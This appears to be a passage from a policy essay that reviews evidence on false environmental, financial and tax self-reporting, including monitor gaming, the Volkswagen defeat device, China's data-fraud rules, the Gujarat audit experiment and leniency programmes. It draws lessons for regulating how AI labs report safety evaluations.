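The risk of prosecution also changes from year to year. Clean Water Act prosecutions fell by 70 per cent in the first two years of Donald Trump's first presidency, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Under Trump, Criminal Prosecutions for Pollution Dropped Sharply*. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports that the government charged 156 defendants with environmental crimes of all kinds in fiscal 2025, the most since 2016. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of those cases involved false reports, because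 the agency no longer publishes data on individual criminal cases, according to EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data.

### Reported releases and monitor readings

The EPA says its criminal programme "protects the integrity of self-reported environmental data". That claim is hard to test because the Clean Water Act created both the permit system and the crime of false reporting. Researchers therefore have no earlier period in which American plants filed these reports without the threat of prosecution.

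Researchers have instead studied how accurate the reports are while the threat exists. Several have used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals that industrial sites release each year. Company employees compile the figures, and the law lets them use reasonable estimates where they have no measurements. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) uses "misreporting" for both fraud and honest error, which are especially hard to separate in this database. The inventory also comes from a different statute, which punishes false figures mainly with civil fines, although section 1001 still applies to deliberate lies. Errors in the inventory are therefore evidence about self-reporting in general more than about the Clean Water Act's criminal penalties.

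*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with chemical concentrations at EPA monitors. Plants had reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always record similar ones. If many plants had cut their emissions as much as they reported, the air around them should usually have improved too. A mismatch does not prove that a particular plant lied, because wind, traffic and other factories also affect a monitor's readings.

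They also looked for signs of invention in the numbers themselves. In many large collections of figures, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law. The expected share of figures that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 per cent should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton applied the test to chemicals whose monitor readings had more low first digits than high ones, and found that the reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit. They concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals. Careless rounding could also disturb the digits, so the test cannot show that anyone intended to deceive.

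Reports of lead emissions later improved, but apparently not because of heavier penalties. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used digit tests to study a 2001 EPA rule that tightened lead reporting. They found that accuracy rose significantly even though the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting apparently fell. They suggest that companies had invested in better ways to track lead because the rule required it, and that the public had become more aware of the danger.

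If this explanation is right, many of the earlier errors probably came from poor measurement, which better systems can correct but the threat of prison may not. But the rule also greatly lowered the amount of lead a site could handle before it had to report. Figures tend to fit Benford's law better when they range widely in size, so adding smaller releases to the data might have improved the fit without making any report more accurate.

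A more recent digit test, *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), examined reports from 7,684 sites in flood-prone areas and concluded that the data contained no widespread errors or manipulation. The share of figures beginning with each digit differed from the share expected under Benford's Law by only about a third of a percentage point on average.

That conclusion is too strong. The test combined releases of all chemicals, so accurate figures for other chemicals could mask false figures for one. Data that fit Benford's law also still fit it after every figure is multiplied by the same number, so the data would pass even if every plant reported exactly half of what it released. A digit test can find some kinds of invented figures, but it cannot detect consistent understatement, which a polluter would usually prefer.

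### Clean air on the days that count

Accurate readings can also give regulators a false picture. Many American air monitors have operated only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA announces in advance. State and local agencies run them, and a city whose readings exceed the federal limit may face stricter regulation. A factory could postpone its dirtiest work until the day after a scheduled reading, and the monitor would correctly record cleaner air.

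Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air quality in monitored areas on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. The data covered 13 years, according to Murez (2021), in *Study*. Air quality was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Neither the weather nor the working week follows the monitors' six-day cycle, so natural variation is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference was greatest when pollution was high and the city was at most risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The largest gaps tended to occur in places with wood product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association.

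Suppose a pollutant averages 10 units on the monitored day and 12 on each of the other five days. The monitor records 10, but the true average is about 11.7. If the limit is 11, a regulator relying on the monitor would wrongly conclude that the city complies.

Local governments can also leave out bad days by switching off the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped working when counties issued air quality alerts, which counties base on their own pollution forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days. The paper then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed a similar pattern. Equipment may fail more often in hot, polluted weather, which could explain the missing samples at a single site but would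 not easily explain why the pattern was concentrated in some cities.

A crime of false reporting covers almost none of this conduct. A plant that delays its polluting work until days without monitoring makes no statement about those days. An agency that switches off a monitor submits true readings with visible gaps, and lies only if it invents a reason for the gaps. A tampering charge would fit the shutdowns better, because switching off a monitor interferes with a required method of measurement. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person did so knowingly, and they could not identify that person from a statistical pattern over several years.

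The Clean Air Act's tampering crime covers some of the ways plants game emissions tests. The EPA has long used it against owners who manipulate stack tests, which measure the gases leaving a chimney. According to the law firm Sidley (2018), manipulation includes failing to run the plant under normal operating conditions during the test. The owner can be guilty even if the instruments work and the report gives their readings correctly. Prosecutors can bring such cases because the rules specify how to conduct the test. An AI law could similarly make it a crime to knowingly undermine a required evaluation, but only if it specified what a proper evaluation involves.

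### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that detected when a car was in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road. It was in about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The laboratory readings were accurate, but Volkswagen concealed the software and lied to regulators by telling them that the cars met the standards.

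Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by driving three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to test diesels on American roads, and expected the results to show that diesels could be clean. Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and both emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the legal limit, one of them up to 35 times as much. After the results came out in 2014, California's air regulator and the EPA investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, when the regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, it admitted using the software.

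Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States, one for seven years. Prosecutors also brought cases against senior managers at Audi and Fiat Chrysler over emissions cheating, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ slow-walks environmental enforcement*.

Those sentences did not deter Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary, from continuing a similar fraud. For more than a decade, Hino sold over 105,000 vehicles and engines in the United States with misleading or fabricated emissions data. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump's EPA Claims Strong Enforcement, But Data Tells a Different Story* reports that the fraud ended when the EPA tested them. Both companies committed fraud despite the constant threat of prosecution, and outside testing exposed both. Two cases cannot show how many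 other companies the threat deterred.

### China's 2017 rule

China changed its law on a known date, which should make the effect of a criminal penalty easier to measure. On December 26, 2016, the country's highest court and highest prosecuting body issued an interpretation of the criminal law, effective January 1, 2017. Under it, a polluter that falsified monitoring data could be guilty of the crime of polluting the environment, regardless of how much it had discharged. Zheng and Cao (2016), in *Court applies criminal law to data fraud*, reported that offenders could receive three to seven years in prison if the consequences were particularly severe. Before the interpretation took effect, the usual penalties were administrative, although a 2015 law allowed officials to detain managers who falsified data.

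Some government employees helped distort pollution readings. In 2016 the authorities detained five environmental officials in Xi'an after someone stuffed cotton into the equipment at an air monitoring station to filter out pollution. In Hanzhong, the local regulator reportedly sent tanker trucks to spray water around monitoring stations, according to the lawyers Davies and Westgate. Unlike the cotton, which made the readings false, the spraying did clean the air, but only near the instruments.

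The change in 2017 was less sharp than it looks, because some people who tampered with monitors already risked prison. A Xi'an court convicted officials in the cotton case of damaging a computer system, an offence that existed before 2017. Courts had also begun to enforce environmental law much more heavily. They handled 4,636 cases of pollution, illegal waste treatment and official misconduct between July 2013 and October 2016, compared with about 20 a year before that.

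The interpretation also made it a crime for a company to save more than 1 million yuan (then about $144,000) by turning off its pollution controls. If plants reported lower emissions in 2017, they might have been running their pollution controls more. Automatic monitors, central government inspections and a reorganization of the monitoring agencies also changed how China collected its data in this period.

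### Chinese readings and satellite data

Cities had a history of adjusting their figures. From about 2008 to 2012, they reported their own "Blue Sky Days", according to a 2026 discussion paper from ABFER, an Asian research network in finance and economics. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) found signs of manipulation, with suspiciously many days falling just on the clean side of the official threshold.

Around the end of 2016, the central government took national air monitoring stations away from local governments and had outside firms run them. It chose the firm for each city, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) finds that its choices were unrelated to the cities' economic or environmental characteristics. Local officials could still give their city's monitoring firm other work. The paper finds that after the reform, the probability that a firm won contracts from a city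 it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

When a city signed such a contract, its reported level of fine particles fell by 6 per cent, but satellite measurements did not change. The firms most likely began to under-report. The study also found that local governments then did less to enforce environmental rules around the monitoring stations. This suggests that officials who had been cleaning the air there no longer needed to once the firms were reporting lower levels. If so, false reporting and cleaning the air only around the stations were substitutes, and a penalty for one may encourage the other.

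The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion and so had the most to gain from cleaner readings. There was no effect in cities whose leaders were 58 or older. The criminal rule took effect at about the same time as the reform and covered outside firms that handled monitoring data, so the threat of prison was evidently not enough to stop the under-reporting. But the study compares readings before and after the contracts, not before and after the rule, so the under-reporting might have been worse without the rule. The study also concerns city air, whereas the 2017 rule was aimed largely at the emissions that plants measure themselves.

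### Carbon data and the 2026 amendments

In August 2023 China extended criminal liability to false documents about greenhouse gas emissions. It had opened a national carbon market in 2021, in which companies that understate their emissions need fewer permits. In March 2022 the environment ministry revealed several cases of falsified data. According to Climate Cooperation China's *Judicial Interpretation of Criminal Law Expanded to Include GHG Data Falsification* (2023), a company's existing fine for misreporting was only 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $4,200), and the rules gave no guidance on punishing consultants who helped.

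The new rule covers those outsiders. Caixin's *Falsifying Carbon Emissions Data Is Now a Crime in China* (2023) reported that people who test emissions, or who compile or verify reports, can receive up to ten years in prison for knowingly providing false documents. They become liable when their illegal income or the losses to others reach 300,000 yuan. The rule therefore increases the risk more directly for the checker than for the emitting company. An AI law could do the same for outside evaluators, who may depend on a lab for future work much as Chinese monitoring firms came to depend on cities.

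China amended its rules again on March 30, 2026. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026) explains that the rule on falsifying automatic monitoring data now explicitly covers permit holders under special supervision and their staff. The rule now also covers data on total phosphorus, total nitrogen, particulate matter and volatile organic compounds. Staff of firms that test vehicle emissions can now be convicted of issuing false certificates, and people who supply software for cheating in those tests can face computer-crime charges. Courts may be more lenient towards offenders who repair the environmental damage.

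The list of pollutants could provide a better test than the 2017 date. The earlier rule named sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, among others, but not particulate matter, so a researcher could compare a plant's reports on those gases with its reports on particulate matter, before and after March 2026. Most other reforms would affect both sets of reports, but the explicit threat of prosecution would be new only for particulate matter. If the gap between reported and independently measured pollution narrowed only for particulate matter, the criminal rule would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the earlier list was open-ended and prosecutors might already have applied it to other pollutants. Satellites also cannot easily separate one plant's emissions from its neighbours', so the researcher would need isolated plants or instruments nearby.

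Until a study makes this kind of comparison, the case that China's criminal rule made reports more accurate is weak. Even a clear improvement would show only that plants were reporting their numbers more truthfully. It would not show whether they had measured on representative days, or whether a city had cleaned only the air around its monitors.

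## Does checking the reports do more than raising the penalty?

Researchers know more about the effect of checking reports than of punishing false ones, because a regulator can add checks at some sites and not others, whereas a new criminal penalty usually applies to everyone at once. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment of this kind, which ran for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat.

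### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

The penalties were severe on paper. The Board could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report and void the auditor's reports on other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But the Board barely looked at the audits because it assumed they were wrong, and an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 (then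 $480) for an audit on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

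The researchers also re-checked some plants that had kept the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were above the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks. Many auditors seem to have made up a figure that would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

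The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the re-checks.

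Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants under the old system. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old-system group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

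The Board's use of penalties probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of its actions against plants less than 50 per cent over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent of those against plants at over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of severe penalties than plants that were slightly over.

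The experiment made auditors much more truthful without raising the penalty for lying, but it did not test a harsher penalty, so it cannot show directly which approach works better. The deterrence condition suggests that a harsher penalty would have done little under the old system, because when nobody checks the readings, an auditor's expected loss from lying is close to zero whatever the penalty.

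Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Something similar seems to have happened in China, where the outside firms that ran air monitors reported cleaner air for cities that gave them other work.

### Automatic monitors and agency reform in China

A government can also prevent people from controlling the measurements used to judge them. China did this when it automated its air monitors, which local officials had reason to tamper with because their superiors assessed them partly on air quality. In *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after each city's switch. Automating a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution suggests that the earlier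 figures were too low.

Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association, the estimated increase was positive in more than 70 per cent of cities, although it was statistically significant in only 33 cities. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false figures had probably left them less protected.

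Differences between the old and new instruments might explain part of the jump. The threat of prison under China's 2017 rule cannot explain it, because the cities switched instruments before that rule existed. But automation did not end the cheating. Officials in Xi'an used cotton to interfere with an automatic monitor at a monitoring station.

In a later reform, which began in December 2016, provinces took over city monitoring centres, including their budgets and staff, which gave city governments less power over them. Xu, Li and Chen (2024), in *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*, compared cities whose provinces had adopted the reform with cities whose provinces had not yet done so. For each month, they subtracted the growth rate of fine-particle pollution measured by satellite from the officially reported growth rate. After the reform,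 the difference fell by 0.018, or about 6 per cent of its standard deviation, and they concluded that officials were manipulating the data less.

The result appears to be the opposite of what more honest reporting should produce. If a city reports that pollution fell by 10 per cent when satellites show a fall of 5 per cent, the measure is minus 5 percentage points, so exaggerating an improvement lowers it. A further fall in the measure after the reform would mean that official figures were improving faster than the satellite figures.

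Xu and colleagues also show that official and satellite figures moved more closely together in 2018–2019 than in 2014–2015. This suggests more honest reporting, but the comparison has no control group, and both the 2017 criminal rule and the switch to outside monitoring firms came between the two periods. The reorganization therefore provides little evidence on whether independent control of monitoring works.

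### Income that someone else reports

Danish employers and banks report much of what people earn directly to the tax authority, so a worker who understates a salary contradicts a figure the authority already has. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authority had chosen at random for a thorough audit.

The audits showed that people evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported, but on 37 per cent of their other income, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, so these rates imply that people hid only about 2 per cent of their income overall. Both kinds of income were subject to the same law and tax authority, yet the evasion rate was more than a hundred times as high for income that no third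 party reported.

The authority audited taxpayers at random, but third-party reporting was not randomly assigned, so some of the gap could exist because self-employed people are more willing to cheat or find their income harder to calculate. A second part of the experiment avoids this problem. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. The letters raised the perceived chance of a check without changing the penalty, and the taxpayers who received them declared more self-reported income.

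Third-party reporting works well for wages because employers already record them for their own purposes and usually gain little by helping workers hide them. Few outsiders have a comparable record of how dangerous an AI model is. An evaluator hired by the lab may have the test results, but it could lose the lab's business by reporting unfavorable ones.

### Audits of company controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows a comparison in which the criminal penalty is the same and only the checking differs. The smallest listed American companies were temporarily exempt from section 404, which requires audits of internal controls, but their executives still faced the criminal penalties of section 906.

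Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this exemption to separate the effect of section 404 from the rest of the Act. Companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, so the checks changed the accounts even where executives already faced prison for lying. Compliance was expensive, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies.

This is weaker evidence for checking than the Gujarat experiment. Conservative accounts can still be inaccurate, and nobody compared these companies' figures with the truth. The cost should matter less for AI, because a large frontier developer can afford an audit that would burden a small company.

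### Employees who expose fraud

Official checkers find only some frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases that outsiders or staff revealed, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 per cent. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each found more than the SEC.

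Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Health care may differ in other ways, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

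Rewarding whistleblowers may prevent fraud as well as expose it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme that pays people who give the SEC information leading to large penalties. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies where such rewards were new with companies whose employees could already claim them under state laws. Accounting fraud became less likely in the first group relative to the second. The programme raised the chance of detection without lengthening any prison sentence, so this is evidence that detection deters fraud in large companies as well as in small factories.

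Insiders may be especially valuable at an AI lab because they can know about results the lab deleted or tests it cancelled. An outside tester can't learn about these by examining the released model. California law protects some of these employees from retaliation but offers them no reward for reporting.

### Reviews of corporate deterrence

Individual studies may be unrepresentative, so Sally Simpson, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues published a systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime in 2014 and a further analysis in 2016. They grouped the studies by whether the government had passed a law, punished offenders, used regulatory tools such as inspections, or combined several approaches.

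Laws and punishments had little consistent effect on their own. Regulatory policies looked more promising when inspections were regular and came with advice or education for the industry. Combining approaches deterred offending most reliably.

These findings fit the evidence from Gujarat and Denmark, but they are a rough guide to false reporting. Many of the underlying studies concern pollution or workplace safety offences, and relatively few are experiments. Governments also tend to punish the companies that offend most, which can make punishment look less effective than it is. A study of a "combination" may also not show which part worked.

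Evidence on companies that prosecutors have caught is similarly mixed. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, studied listed American companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. Some pleaded guilty, while others avoided conviction through an agreement that usually required internal reforms and often an independent monitor.

Companies with such agreements were less likely to face another prosecution or SEC action over their accounts, but more likely to break other regulations. Among companies that had committed financial crimes, those that pleaded guilty were more likely to have weak internal controls afterwards. Prosecutors decide which companies are offered an agreement, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Shirley also cites Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies committed fewer violations while a monitor was in place and more after the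 monitor left. If that is right, labs need further audits even after they pass one.

### When checks have no consequences

The best argument against relying on checks also comes from Gujarat. During the audit experiment, the researchers and the Board doubled the rate of official inspections at randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these plants complied only slightly more than the others, so more checking alone is not enough.

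The extra inspections went to plants at random, whereas the Board normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one ordinary inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. In a 2014 version of the paper, they calculate that the average extra inspection imposed about half the cost on a plant that an ordinary one did. A plant has little reason to change when an inspector finds a small violation that the Board will not punish.

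The two experiments tested different changes, which helps explain their different results. The audit experiment changed how the people writing the reports were rewarded, and in the experiment's second year a false report could reduce an auditor's pay. The inspection experiment sent more officials to plants without increasing the penalties for small violations. Checking worked well where someone would be worse off if caught.

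Executives caught misreporting often lose less than one might expect. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, estimated what senior officers gained and lost in serious misreporting cases between 2003 and 2015. The gains included bonuses and profits from selling shares. The losses included fines, lost earnings and the fall in the value of their shares when the misconduct became public.

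The average officer gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million, but 25.9 per cent came out ahead despite being caught. Most of the losses came from falling share prices and lost jobs. In one case, a finance chief whom the SEC charged with accounting fraud paid $130,000 in fines and repayments but lost about $7.1 million on shares. The officers who profited usually held fewer shares, and only 7 per cent of them lost their jobs around the time of discovery.

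The study also shows how detection and penalties depend on each other. Amiram and colleagues asked how many of these officers would have found misreporting worthwhile if they had known the gains and losses in advance:

| Chance of detection | Share of officers for whom misreporting would pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 78% |
| 25% | Just over half |
| 95% | 28% |

Better detection would deter many of these officers, but even if detection were nearly certain, more than a quarter would still have a reason to lie, and only a larger loss when caught could change that. If the chance of detection were only 5 per cent, an officer with the average gain of $10 million would have to lose more than $200 million when caught, far more than most people own.

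The estimate of 25.9 per cent needs care because it combines three groups of cases. In the group where companies had merely corrected their accounts and their share price had fallen sharply, 32.1 per cent of officers gained, but some of those corrections may have followed honest errors. Of the 37 officers in SEC fraud cases, only one gained. The researchers left officers under investigation by the Justice Department out of the SEC group because they could not put a monetary value on prison. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how well criminal penalties work, and could even support them, since prison is one way to deter an officer who would profit after paying a fine.

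Regulators also have limited resources, and liars may adapt to how regulators use them. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sensibly concentrates on the company with the most suspicious accounts. Other companies notice and commit more fraud until the regulator catches the first one and turns to them. In the model, enforcement reduces fraud for a while but never eliminates it.

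The paper's evidence is indirect. It uses the volatility implied by a company's stock option prices as a proxy for the uncertainty that fraud creates, but many honest businesses are volatile too. The problem it describes should also be smaller for AI. Gujarat's Board oversees about 20,000 plants, but there are so few large frontier developers that a regulator could check each one every year.

### What to build first

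No study has compared a harsher penalty with better checks in the same industry, so the case for putting checks first rests on separate evidence about each. In Gujarat, Denmark and China, reports became more accurate when lies became easier to detect, without any new criminal penalty. There is much weaker evidence that new criminal penalties made company accounts or pollution reports more accurate. That may be partly because such penalties are hard to study, but a regulator choosing where to spend its first budget still has better reason to spend it on checking.

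A legislature would first make reports checkable. It could require labs to record which tests they ran, which version of a model they tested and what the results were, and to keep those records where an outsider can inspect them. Without records, an auditor has nothing to compare with the report, and a prosecutor has little evidence of a lie.

Letting labs choose and pay their own auditors would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat a random sample of their work. Rewarding employees who reveal hidden results would help catch what auditors cannot see.

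Audits need to carry consequences from the start, because the inspection experiment suggests that companies will mostly ignore findings that have none. California's $1 million cap on civil fines is too low to deter a lie that saves a valuable launch. A larger civil fine, or the power to delay a release until the lab corrects its report, would give labs a reason to act on an audit without requiring proof of what any individual knew.

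A criminal penalty for knowingly false reporting would complement these measures. It costs little to enact, and it would matter most for officers whom fines don't deter and for anyone who deceives an auditor or destroys records. If a legislature enacts it but delays the audits, prosecutors will depend on leaks and accidents to learn that a report was false.

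## Does leniency bring out more self-reports?

Audits, leaks and prosecutions all depend on someone other than the liar discovering the lie. Leniency gives a firm a reason to come forward first, by reducing or waiving the penalty if it reports its own violation. The self-reporting models predict that a firm will confess if the penalty for confessing is no greater than the expected penalty for silence. American agencies have tried leniency with polluters, price-fixers, companies that pay bribes, and pilots.

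### The EPA Audit Policy

The EPA adopted its Audit Policy in 1995, and the current version took effect in May 2000. It divides each civil fine into two parts. One part recovers the money the firm saved by breaking the rule. The other, the "gravity-based" part, reflects how serious the violation was, and it is the only part the EPA can waive under the policy.

Suppose a plant saved $300,000 by not installing a filter, and the gravity-based part of its fine would be $500,000. If the plant meets all nine conditions, it pays at most the $300,000. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, the EPA waives 75 per cent of the gravity-based part, and the plant pays at most $425,000.

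According to the EPA, the firm has 21 days to tell the agency in writing once any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. It usually has 60 days from discovery to correct the problem. It must also cooperate and take steps to prevent a recurrence.

The remaining conditions exclude many violations. A firm gets no credit for a problem it found through legally required monitoring, or one that a regulator would probably have found anyway. It cannot use the policy if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same site within the past three years, or if the violation is part of a pattern across several of its sites within the past five. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an order or settlement.

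Under the EPA's policy, a firm that discloses a crime can avoid a recommendation for prosecution, even if it did not find the crime through a systematic audit. But the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, and the EPA can still recommend prosecuting individual managers and employees.

In 2015 the EPA opened an online portal that processes routine civil disclosures automatically because, it said, the volume of self-reports had "taxed" its ability to resolve them. Firms still report possible crimes outside the portal. The policy was still available in mid-2026.

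### Who discloses, and what happens next

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied which facilities used the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Both fear and leniency therefore seem to matter. However, the link between inspections and disclosure may have causes other than fear. Inspectors tend to visit plants they suspect, and those plants may have more to confess. An inspection can also alert managers to problems they had not noticed.

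In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) found that American hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later, a second reward that the policy does not mention. The reduction was larger for facilities with poor compliance records. Stafford pointed out that a facility might therefore disclose strategically. For example, a plant with a serious leak could report a missing label to lower the chance that inspectors visit and find the leak.

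In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short tested whether regulators were right to scrutinize firms less after they disclosed violations. They too found that regulators moved enforcement away from these firms. The firms went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, so on average they had earned the lighter treatment. But the same researchers reported in 2010 that firms with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. If Stafford is right, disclosing violations reduces inspections most for firms with such histories.

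Critics of the Audit Policy also say that it mostly attracts reports of trivial violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares violations that firms disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically more minor and more often involved missing or faulty paperwork.

The policy's rules explain part of this, because they exclude the most harmful violations. Paperwork violations can matter too. A fire crew may rely on a factory's list of stored chemicals, and in AI regulation the relevant violation is a faulty report. Toffel and Short's results also suggest that a minor confession can accompany real improvement. But none of this shows that the policy persuades firms to admit serious wrongdoing they could have hidden.

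### Cartels, companies and pilots

The evidence that leniency exposes serious crimes is much stronger for cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. In 1993 the Justice Department began guaranteeing that the first firm in a cartel to confess would avoid criminal charges, provided that no investigation had begun and the firm met conditions such as full cooperation. Managers and staff of that firm who cooperate also avoid charges. The firm must still compensate its victims, and firms that confess later can hope only for a lighter sentence.

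Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied 20 years of American cartel cases. The number of cartels the government discovered rose soon after the leniency policy changed and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend on the assumptions of Miller's model.

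Leniency deters cartels partly by making members afraid that one of the others will report them. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo, 2015), laboratory participants could form cartels under different rules. When the first member to report received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of detecting them without a report. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered much more. A harsh penalty can therefore deter without inspections when several people share a secret and each can escape punishment by revealing it first.

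A lab that falsifies a report has no rival firm that could turn it in, but several of its employees may know the truth. Giving immunity to the first employee who comes forward could create a similar race to confess inside the company. Immunity would work less well if only one person knew, or if everyone involved had too much to gain from the launch to confess.

The Justice Department makes a broader offer to companies that have committed other crimes. Under the revised policy its Criminal Division issued in May 2025, the department commits to not prosecuting a company that voluntarily reports its crime, cooperates fully, repairs the damage and has no aggravating circumstances, such as especially severe harm. Earlier versions promised only a presumption against prosecution. In March 2026 the department extended the policy to nearly all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. A company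 that avoids prosecution this way must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. It must also hand over what it knows about the people responsible, including any of its executives.

An early version of the policy, limited to foreign bribery, began as a trial in 2016. Companies made 30 voluntary disclosures in the next 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. But the department was also hiring more bribery prosecutors, and the FBI had set up new squads to investigate these cases, so the increase could reflect fear of detection as much as the offer of leniency.

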